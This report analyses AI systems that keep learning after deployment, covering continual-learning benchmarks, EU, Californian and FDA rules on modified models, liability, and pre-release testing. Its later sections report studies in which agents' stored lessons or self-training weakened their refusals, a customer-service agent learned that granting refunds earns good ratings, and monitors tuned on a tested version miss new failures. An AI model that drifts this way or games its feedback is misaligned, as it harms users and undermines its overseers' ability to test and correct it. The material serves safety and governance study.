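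Forgetting only partly explains the delay. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because every test report, security review and sign-off applies to one exact set of weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also raises concerns about privacy, poisoned data and how to undo a bad update. It predicts that weight updating will be adopted first in valuable, high-volume work with clear feedback, a description that fits Cursor's business well.

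### How much systems gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured learning in six fields, including programming, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned. The researchers ran each system with its accumulated experience, ran it again with a fresh start on every question, and calculated:

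gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. Special memory tools did no better. With GPT-5.4, a tool called Mem0 matched the plain history at about 20%, while ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Stronger models released since then may not be better learners. Claude Opus 4.7 had a gain of 19.5%, below the cheaper Sonnet, although the margins of error overlap.

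In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning from context with weight updates, which Asawa and colleagues did not test. They gave a model with 9 billion parameters 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in a software library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. They scored 16 attempts at each task before the model could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Some versions of the model kept records of earlier attempts in the context window. Others updated a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, which made the steps in above-average attempts more likely.

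| Average success rate | No records in context | Best method of keeping records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights frozen | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Learning from context helped most. Adding weight updates to the best context-based method improved results by only about two points. In the simulated laboratory, records of earlier attempts raised the success rate from 15.6% to 53.2%.

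Some weight updates made the model perform worse. In another version, the model learned to imitate what it would have written if it had seen either a successful attempt or the feedback alone. Its average success rate fell to 27.1%, and its success rate at managing files fell from 57.7% to 44.8%.

Cursor's figures come from real customers but are harder to interpret. In its trials, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't say how long they took, so the figures don't show whether the improvement continues or levels off.

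### New skills or local knowledge

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from particular facts it holds, such as a customer's billing record. Most of the gains measured so far look more like knowledge of a particular setting than new capabilities. In Mirtaheri's experiment, the agents that kept records succeeded more often partly because they no longer had to look things up. For example, their searches of the apps' documentation fell almost to zero.

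Agents with records also skipped checks they still needed. On the last database task in one run, the agent with records submitted its answer without first running a trial query in any of its 16 attempts, while the frozen version always ran one.

Some of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested showed almost no gain when they were first given a new version of a task, so they had mostly learned about the old version. Cursor's Tab also improved in a limited way. After training on users' reactions, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had apparently learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers but doesn't improve its ability to write code.

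The best evidence for new skills comes from weight updates. In the simulated laboratory, reinforcement learning alone doubled the success rate to 31.8%. The agent still surveyed its surroundings about as often as the frozen version did, so it probably hadn't just memorized where things were. When Mirtaheri and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with records in context, the agent also went back to checking its work more often. SEAL's gain, from 0% to 72.5%, is larger but comes from eight hand-picked puzzles. The model that edited its own weights is a doubtful case, because an edit that helps a model finish its answers may only bring out an ability it already had.

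Another, more general reason to think learning in use can add capability is that it can use the same methods as post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress in AI. Those methods work the same way before and after release. The gains depend on how much good feedback a system gets and how much its developer will spend on training from it. A company with hundreds of millions of users has plenty of feedback, though much of it reflects users' tastes rather than whether an answer was right.

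Local knowledge can matter for safety even without new skills. Suppose the assistant for network administrators in the earlier example never updates its weights but keeps notes on one customer's old servers and unpatched software. It would be no better at hacking in general, but it could break into that customer's network more easily than the version testers saw.

An evaluator could separate skill from local knowledge by letting an agent learn from a hundred tasks in one company's network and then testing it in another's. Asawa, Mirtaheri and their colleagues tested systems in the setting where they had learned, or in a variation of it, and over tens of consecutive tasks rather than months of work. Forgetting needs a separate test, such as the one in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which trains 20 facts into a model one at a time and checks whether it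 can still use all the earlier ones. Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, but its published gains are in speed and customers' reactions. No one seems to have published a measurement of what a frontier model can do after months of weight updates from use.

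## When the law treats a changed system as new

In the earlier example, an assistant for network administrators learned every night, and by September it could do what it had failed to do in tests in March. Whether its developer has new duties in September depends partly on whether the law treats the changed assistant as a new model. European and Californian rules differ on this, and neither approach fits a system that changes a little every night.

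### One model from pre-training to retirement

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's "lifecycle" begins when the provider starts the large pre-training run. It includes everything the provider, or anyone acting for the provider, later does to the model, before or after release. The provider can fine-tune the model for medicine, compress it to run on a laptop or retrain it every night on customers' corrections, and it legally remains the same model.

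Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a model that a company had changed itself could have counted as a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The final version rules this out.

This helps with overseeing systems that learn, because a provider can't shed its duties by arguing that the model it notified the Commission about no longer exists. If the model has systemic risk, the provider has to keep assessing that risk. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before "key decisions" in the model's life.

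The disadvantage is that the model never counts as new, so nothing in its development triggers a new assessment. When engineers prepare a big update, the decision to release it is an obvious time for a thorough assessment. A system that updates itself every two hours has no comparable release decision, so the provider has to choose when to assess it.

The rule also affects older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle. A model released in July 2025 could therefore keep learning for two years and still count as an old model. This probably matters little for the leading chatbots, whose developers tend to replace their models sooner.

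### Whether computation after release counts

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that the compute counted toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold includes compute meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Recitals are explanatory passages before an EU law's articles. They help courts interpret the law but don't create duties of their own. On a strict reading of Recital 111, the count stops on the day of release. A model released at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the threshold, however much it learned afterwards.

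The guidelines, however, suggest that training after release can count toward the threshold. They tell providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which in the European Commission's view includes the time when people are using it. There would be little reason to keep monitoring if training after release never counted.

The two texts can be reconciled in two ways. The recital's word "includes" leaves room for the total to contain other things. Or a provider could treat each update as a separate deployment, so that Monday night's training takes place before Tuesday's deployment. This fits poorly with the idea of a single model, but it gives the same total. The Commission's reading seems better, since an ability is no less dangerous if it appears after release. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a provider that wanted to stay below the threshold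 could argue for the strict reading in court.

Even on the Commission's reading, it isn't clear how to add up the compute when each user has a private copy that learns separately. Its broad idea of a model suggests one total for all the copies. But under the guidelines, providers should also count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests a separate total for each copy, because what one accountant's copy learns about tax law doesn't improve anyone else's.

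Another problem, which the guidelines don't address, is that a company might train its model on the best of the answers it has given to customers. Ordinary inference doesn't count, but generating private synthetic data does, including discarded samples, and these answers began as the first and later became the second. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes a trillion tokens a day uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If all of its answers counted as samples, including the ones the company never trained on, they would add 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days. A provider could reasonably argue that they shouldn't count because it would have produced them anyway.

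### When somebody else changes the model

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, an actor other than the original provider who changes a model. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original:

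C_mod > C_original / 3

When the modifier trains the whole model, the parameter count is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The test is then whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given set of documents takes more compute with a large model than with a small one, and a fixed threshold would have treated the two unequally.

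A modifier that doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. These fallback values are usually stricter than a third of the original's actual compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third is 10²⁶, about 30 times the fallback. So a developer that keeps its compute secret makes its customers more likely to become providers by accident.

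A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification and summarize the data it used. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The rule also applies if the start-up Larch trims and retrains the large company's weights, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Larch can use up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for retraining before it counts as a provider under the test. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

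Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that when a modification falls below the threshold, the duties formally stay with the original provider, even though it didn't make the change. There is an exception if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark. The modifier may also have duties for the product it builds around the model, because the Act regulates models and systems separately, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

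It seems odd to leave the original provider responsible for changes it may know nothing about. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that a provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. That implies providers can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful because a tiny fraction of the original compute is enough to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

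The guidelines rely on proxies, such as the compute and data used for the modification. A more direct approach would be to measure how much the model's behavior has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, describe two ways to do this. An evaluator could compare the two versions' abilities, or compare their answers to the same questions one by one. Direct measurement would catch a small but dangerous modification if the evaluator asked the right questions. However, it would cost more, and a company couldn't be sure of the result before it started work.

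When a system learns in use, the hardest question is who counts as the modifier. Suppose an architect corrects a chatbot's drawings every day, and the provider's servers use the corrections to train her copy. She supplied everything the copy learned, but she has never seen its weights and can change them only through her corrections. In a footnote, the European Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through a provider's servers as an example. If control decides the question, the provider is the modifier, so her copy is still the provider's model and the one-third rule doesn't apply.

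If a user downloads an open model and lets it learn on her own computer, she controls the weights and is the modifier. Many business arrangements are less clear. A bank might rent servers from a cloud company, run a licensed model on them, and hold the only key to the adapter that stores what the model has learned. The Commission's AI Office has published answers to common questions, but they leave such cases to judgement. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may change with how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

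### Substantially modified versions in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and also for "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments for the modified version.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The law also requires the developer to follow that framework. The developer can relax its standard, but it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what standard they use.

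This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, and a developer is better placed than a legislature to judge which changes matter in its own models. But the law also leaves open which version to use for comparison. Suppose the network assistant succeeds in 4% of its attempts to break into a test network in March, and learning adds 0.2 percentage points a night. After 180 nights, it succeeds in 40%. A developer that compares each version with the previous night's will never find a substantial modification, even though the success rate has risen tenfold since the March version described in its last report. A sensible framework would compare each version with the last one reported, and the state could recommend this without changing the law.

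Learning driven by users raises the same doubt here as in Europe. The compute total in the state's law covers modifications that "the developer applies". That probably includes training that the developer's software runs on the developer's servers, even if users supplied the examples, but not training on a user's computer.

### A worked example

Take a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters, trained on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, its training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the EU threshold for systemic risk. After release, a copy of the model learns from one user's work, about 10 million tokens a year, or the length of 125 novels. This adds:

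6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year

A third of the original compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to train the model on 5 × 10¹² tokens. One user would need 500,000 years to supply that much text. If text from all users updates the same weights, 500,000 users can supply it in one year.

The table applies the EU rules to four ways of learning, assuming that compute after release counts.

| Who learns, and how | Training compute added in a year | Probable result |
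| --- | --- | --- |
| One user's private copy, on the provider's servers | 6 × 10¹⁸ | Same model, no new duties |
| The provider pools the learning of 500,000 users | 3 × 10²⁴ | Same model, above 10²⁵ after four months |
| A downstream company pools the learning of 500,000 customers | 3 × 10²⁴ | The company becomes a provider after about a year |
| A shared memory, with fixed weights | 0 | Same model, no new duties |

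The private copy's training adds less than a millionth to the model's total training compute. That increase is a poor measure of what the copy can do, because a virologist could teach it a good deal with 125 novels' worth of laboratory notes. If regulators added up the compute of 500,000 such copies, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after four months, although no single copy would have changed much.

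When the provider pools the learning, the same total passes the threshold after four months, and there is no doubt about how to count copies. The provider can predict this from its rate of training, so it should notify the European Commission in advance. It then takes on the duties for systemic risk. On the strict reading of recital 111, the model's compute stays at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission or take on those duties.

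After four months, the total compute behind the downstream company's modified model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it isn't clear that anyone has to report it. The original provider didn't do the extra training, and the company hasn't yet used a third of the original compute, the point at which it becomes a provider. It reaches that point after a year. Because the compute behind inherited weights counts, its model's total is then about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

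If the company neither knew nor could estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the fallback value of 3.3 × 10²² would apply. The company would then become a provider after about four days rather than a year, even though its own training would be the same.

The shared memory adds nothing to the count, even if it holds the lessons of all 500,000 users. Yet stored records can help more than weight updates, as they did in the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues. A company could therefore avoid new duties, without losing performance, by storing records instead of updating weights.

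In California, the provider's pooled model would need about 30 years at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year to reach 10²⁶ operations and become a frontier model. For a model already above that threshold, the developer has to apply its own standard for substantial modification, regardless of how much compute is added.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device, and may need it again before making a significant change. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer can now include a *predetermined change control plan* in its first application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again.

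A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons. The manufacturer describes the modifications it intends to make, sets out a protocol for making them that includes criteria each new version must meet, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA began working toward this approach with a discussion paper in 2019 and issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission and that the guidance includes a flowchart for identifying them.

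The manufacturer of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorized along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

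Such plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of those 28 devices were in radiology. These authorizations came before the August 2025 guidance, which may have encouraged more manufacturers to use such plans.

The plans also don't amount to approval of continual learning. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI, reports that as of June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers generally lock these devices before sale, and even a change within an approved plan requires controlled validation, so the FDA in effect approves a series of frozen versions. *AEGIS* adds that the agency's database of adverse events can't capture a slow decline in a program's accuracy, because no single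 day's decline is a reportable event.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. The Act regulates these systems, which are finished products with a stated purpose, separately from general-purpose models. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

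Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. The Brussels research centre CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that changes in performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The exception covers learning from users' feedback, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, a hiring tool could retrain itself on recent applications if its provider had planned for this and set limits on how far its accuracy might vary between men and women.

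Nobody has much experience with Article 43(4) yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June.

CERRE describes how an approved change to one AI system in a hospital could make two others perform worse, even though those two haven't changed. The first system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. The second uses this estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide when to alert the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes its estimates more accurate, but the other two systems are still set up for the old estimates.

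A provider could also make many small changes, each within the rules, that together transform the product. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether the changes add up to a substantial modification. It offers this only as a possible backstop, to be weighed against the cost, and wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the series that includes the report, so CERRE's concern about burdens isn't surprising. The periodic check is a good idea whether or not routine updates should be exempt.

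### Plans for general-purpose systems

Fibresolve does one job, and two percentages largely describe how well it performs, so its manufacturer could say in advance what a successful update would look like. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't list what the assistant will learn from millions of people, because much of the value of learning in use comes from learning things the developer didn't think of.

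CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack a conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a later version with. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models also don't require a regulator's approval before release, so nobody is responsible for approving a plan.

A plan might still work if it limited how the system learns instead of listing what it will learn. For the network assistant, the developer might commit to training only a small adapter, on corrections from verified customers, with a maximum number of tokens per night. The developer would withhold any update that let the assistant succeed in more than 5% of attempts on a fixed set of break-in tasks, and would keep old versions in case it needed to undo a bad update. Cursor already trains, tests and releases updates to its coding models in a repeating cycle, so such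 a plan wouldn't require a new way of working.

Limits like these protect only against abilities that somebody thought to test for. This is less of a problem for Fibresolve, which can't learn chemistry by accident. The approach is also harder when every user has a private copy, since the developer can't fully test a million copies a night. The developer would have to approve the learning procedure instead, perhaps by trying to teach sample copies dangerous skills and seeing whether the limits held.

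Advance plans look more practical for narrow products built on general-purpose models, although these products can change when the underlying model does. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which changes the tool's accuracy considerably. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends on what the vendor planned for. If the underlying model learned every night, it would in effect be replaced every night, and the vendor couldn't promise that its tool would stay within any limits. To make that promise, the vendor would need a frozen version of the model or a commitment from the model's provider about how far the model could change.

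California already requires large developers to publish how they decide when a model is substantially modified. One of them could easily test a full change plan by publishing it in the same document. Regulators could then see whether the plan's limits held before making such plans compulsory.

### Who answers for what a system has learned

The AI Act's rules on who counts as a model's provider don't determine who is liable for harm the model causes. The Commission says in its guidelines that they don't apply to liability law. Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem with an example from insurance. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialized tool. Over time, the tool learns from an insurance agent's work and begins to discriminate illegally against clients,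 though the agent didn't intend this.

There is a case for holding each of them liable. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably knows the least about how models learn and has no way to test for bias. The software company chose to bring a general tool into an industry with particular legal risks. The developer has the most expertise, but its own model didn't discriminate, and it may never have seen the agent's version.

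Wilf-Townsend's broader point is that control over AI models is becoming separated from knowledge of them. Laboratories are currently a natural target for regulation because they understand models best and also decide what the models can do. If users' everyday work can permanently change a model, some of that control passes to people who can't examine the result.

The EU rules don't resolve this well. The agent's corrections would use far less than a third of the original compute, and the software company's retraining might also use less than a third, so the duties for the model would stay with the developer. But CERRE finds no direct duty on third parties to tell the original provider that they have modified a system, and notes that a provider with many customers may find it impossible to monitor them all.

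A third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, such as a tool for pricing life and health insurance, becomes its new provider. Read literally, this rule could make the insurance agent responsible for a conformity assessment because of what the tool learned from ordinary work. A regulator would probably avoid that result by finding that the agent had used the system, not modified it, but the Act doesn't clearly say so.

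Liability is easier to assign in principle when the misuse is deliberate. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding a user liable for intentionally teaching a model to do something illegal. But such users may be hard to find or too poor to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter them. Legislators would then have to decide how much responsibility a developer bears for selling a model that users can change in this way.

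Control over the learning process seems a reasonable starting point for assigning responsibility, because whoever runs the training can decide which feedback the system learns from, test the result and reverse a bad update. In the insurance example, the responsible party would be the software company if it hosted the tool, or the developer if all the copies ran on the developer's servers. This matches the Commission's emphasis on control over the weights. A court could still assign part of the blame to a careless user.

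This approach works less well when a model learns on the user's own computer, because the person in control may have no expertise. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might respond by examining individual copies or by restricting how developers allow their models to change. Examining copies would reveal a good deal about their users, since what a private copy has learned is largely a record of its user's work.

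## Testing a system that will go on learning

Testing before release relies on the assumption that a model will answer a question the same way no matter who asks or when. Learning after release breaks both parts of this assumption, though some kinds of learning do so more severely than others.

Learning within a session causes the fewest problems for testing. Users can sometimes get a model to comply with requests it first refused by continuing a long conversation, but testers can hold long conversations too. A stored memory is harder to test, because a copy that has worked at a law firm for a year relies on notes that no tester has read. If the system updates its weights, the tested version may no longer be in use anywhere.

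In his essay on learning during deployment for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez worries only about weight updates. He points out that a company can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights, but experiments show that notes alone can make an agent much less safe.

Developers also monitor systems after release, for example with a second model that checks the system's answers for signs of misuse. They tune these monitors on the version they tested. As the system learns, a monitor may raise false alarms about requests the system now handles properly, or miss new kinds of failure. The monitor is therefore most likely to fail when the original tests are also out of date.

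Even when a model doesn't learn after release, it is hard for outsiders to confirm that the version being served is the one that was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of them fully documented the link between the version in a published safety evaluation and the version customers were using, though the two may well be the same.

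### What learning does to safety

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. Agents built on seven models first did ordinary web tasks or simulated household chores and saved short lessons from them, while the models' weights stayed the same. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, and software added the three most relevant lessons to the context window.

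All seven agents carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. On one set of browser tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases were smaller on a second set of web tasks, at about 2 to 7 percentage points.

Longer prompts can make a model less reliable whatever they contain, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the lessons and padded the agent's instructions to the same total length. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out when they kept adding lessons as they worked.

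| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Padding instead of lessons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Padding had little effect, so the content of the lessons must explain most of the change. The lessons described how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop, which seems to have pushed the agents toward acting. The cause was less worrying in 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned unsafe. In those cases, the lessons mainly corrected formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing the task, so the agent had seemed safe only because of those errors.

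When agents also remembered harmful tasks that they had refused, they carried out fewer harmful requests. But they also started to refuse harmless ones.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent with 480 billion parameters. The agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and wrote notes summarizing the strategies that worked. With these notes in its context window, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4% before the three rounds. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, so in about a quarter of cases it apparently neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

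The same researchers followed a customer service agent through 100 rounds of simulated work and tested it every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a tester who stopped at round 50 would have passed it. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The study used one model and ten test questions, so it is weak evidence of how often such changes happen.

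Changes to the weights reduced safety more gradually. Shao and his co-authors tested models that had written their own coding problems and trained on them. All had become less safe, though some were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. When the researchers repeated the training with two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined slowly over 200 steps. An agent that had practiced using a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's safety score only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%.

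This self-training took place in a laboratory before anyone used the models, so it only resembles learning in use. One-off fine-tuning is a more distant comparison, but it can also weaken a model's safety training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated areas too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention another case, in which a model talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality.

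These fine-tuning results bear on continual learning only by analogy. Betley's team picked insecure examples on purpose, while a system that keeps learning in use learns from whatever its users happen to do. The analogy still has some force because both kinds of training update the model's weights in the same way and can affect behavior that nobody meant to change.

Learning after release may be especially likely to weaken a model's safety. Developers usually do safety training near the end, which leaves little later training that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post, argues that learning after release removes this advantage. Users may also teach a model to refuse less. In one of Barez's scenarios, programmers object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. An assistant that learns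 from users' satisfaction would gradually refuse less, without anyone having attacked it. Goemans and colleagues add that malicious users could deliberately feed a system harmful examples.

Small losses in safety can add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations, it keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original compliance. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the rate of loss stays constant. In most of Zhao's experiments, the agents' safety fell early on and then leveled off, but in runs of more than 800 steps it kept falling.

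### Testing how a system develops

Testing the system again after every update would be very expensive if every user had a separate copy. It could also spoil the tests, as Barez notes, because a system that learns from everything it does may learn to pass them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying, before release, how a system changes as it learns. They describe the system at any moment by its *behavioral profile*, which covers what it can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do, such as refuse or deceive (its propensities). Their method has five steps.

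1. Evaluators build a simulated environment and put many copies of the system to work there over many sessions. The tasks can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the system's answers, or from the system's own choices. Some of the simulated users should be attackers.
2. The copies receive feedback and learn from it just as they would in the real product.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test each copy. Because learning is off, the tests don't become lessons.
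4. The results show which profiles the system can reach, and how often ordinary use or an attack leads to a dangerous one.
5. The evaluators use these records to train a monitor. Given a copy's current state and the inputs it is about to receive, the monitor predicts the copy's later profile and how uncertain that prediction is.

For the assistant that learns network administration, the developer might simulate 1,000 customers for six months and test each month how well every copy can break into computer systems. Suppose 30 copies became good at it, and nearly all of them had worked for security firms. The developer would then know before release which customers' copies to limit. After release, the monitor could warn that a real copy was developing in the same way, ideally before it became dangerous.

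This proposal includes no experiments. The closest precedent it cites is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior changes as evidence builds up in its context window. Nobody has shown that forecasts would work over months of stored memories or weight updates.

### Why good results may not carry over

Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

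δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt)

where t is time and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference between two copies doubles every week. A difference of one part in a million would then become as large as the whole system in about 20 weeks. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten weeks. Weather forecasts have this problem even though meteorologists understand the physics well.

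A system may also have several stable end states, or attractors, and tests that reach only one of them won't reveal the others. The refund agent may be an example. Refunds brought good ratings, which taught it to give more refunds, and a habit like that can be hard to break. If every simulated copy happened to avoid the first refund, the tests would never show the habit.

It isn't known whether AI systems that learn in use have either problem, though both seem plausible. Finding one copy that reaches a dangerous end state proves that such a state exists, but evaluators can't prove that none exists, because they would have to rule it out for every possible sequence of experiences.

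Evaluators can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the risk from ordinary use. Suppose 1,000 simulated copies all remain safe. If each copy had a probability p of becoming dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.003, so evaluators could be fairly confident that no more than 0.3% of copies would become dangerous. With a million users, that still allows up to 3,000 dangerous copies. The limit also holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and an attacker will look for the rare sequence of inputs that the simulation missed.

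*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves a related limit for "black-box" tests, in which evaluators see only a model's answers. Such tests cannot guarantee that a model will remain aligned (continue to behave as its developers intend) after an update, because two models that give the same answers can react differently to the same further training. The proof doesn't show that most models that pass will become misaligned.

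### Objections and possible designs

Some people think existing tools are enough because filters can already block harmful answers, whatever the system has learned. Pacchiardi and his co-authors agree that filters will remain useful for things like abusive language, but expect them to miss some new abilities or detect them too late.

Developers already test for future changes by fine-tuning copies of a model before release to see how dangerous it could become. These tests ignore what each deployed copy will actually experience, but deliberately training a copy to be dangerous seems an easy substitute for a simulation, at least when evaluators know which ability they fear. It is less useful for finding habits nobody had thought of, like the refund agent's.

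A third objection is that testing AI agents thoroughly is already impossible, because users keep building new ones on top of released models. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is another reason to study how systems behave in use. These new agents also mean that it was never entirely safe to assume that people would use the same version that was tested.

The most pessimistic view is that no general-purpose system can learn freely and still be predictable. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, so the paper recommends that evaluators start by testing existing products that have memory, and that developers prefer designs that are easier to test.

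One such design uses a *contractive* update rule, under which two copies that receive the same inputs become more alike. If each update shrinks the difference between them by 10%, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). This makes forecasts much easier, but the lessons that made the copies different fade at the same rate, and users want a system that remembers what they taught it.

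Developers could also limit how much a system learns before its next test, so that it never changes more than the monitor can reliably predict. A "circuit breaker" could pause learning, or restore an earlier version, when forecasts become unreliable. Restoring a version is easy if the developer has kept it, but users lose anything useful the system has learned since.

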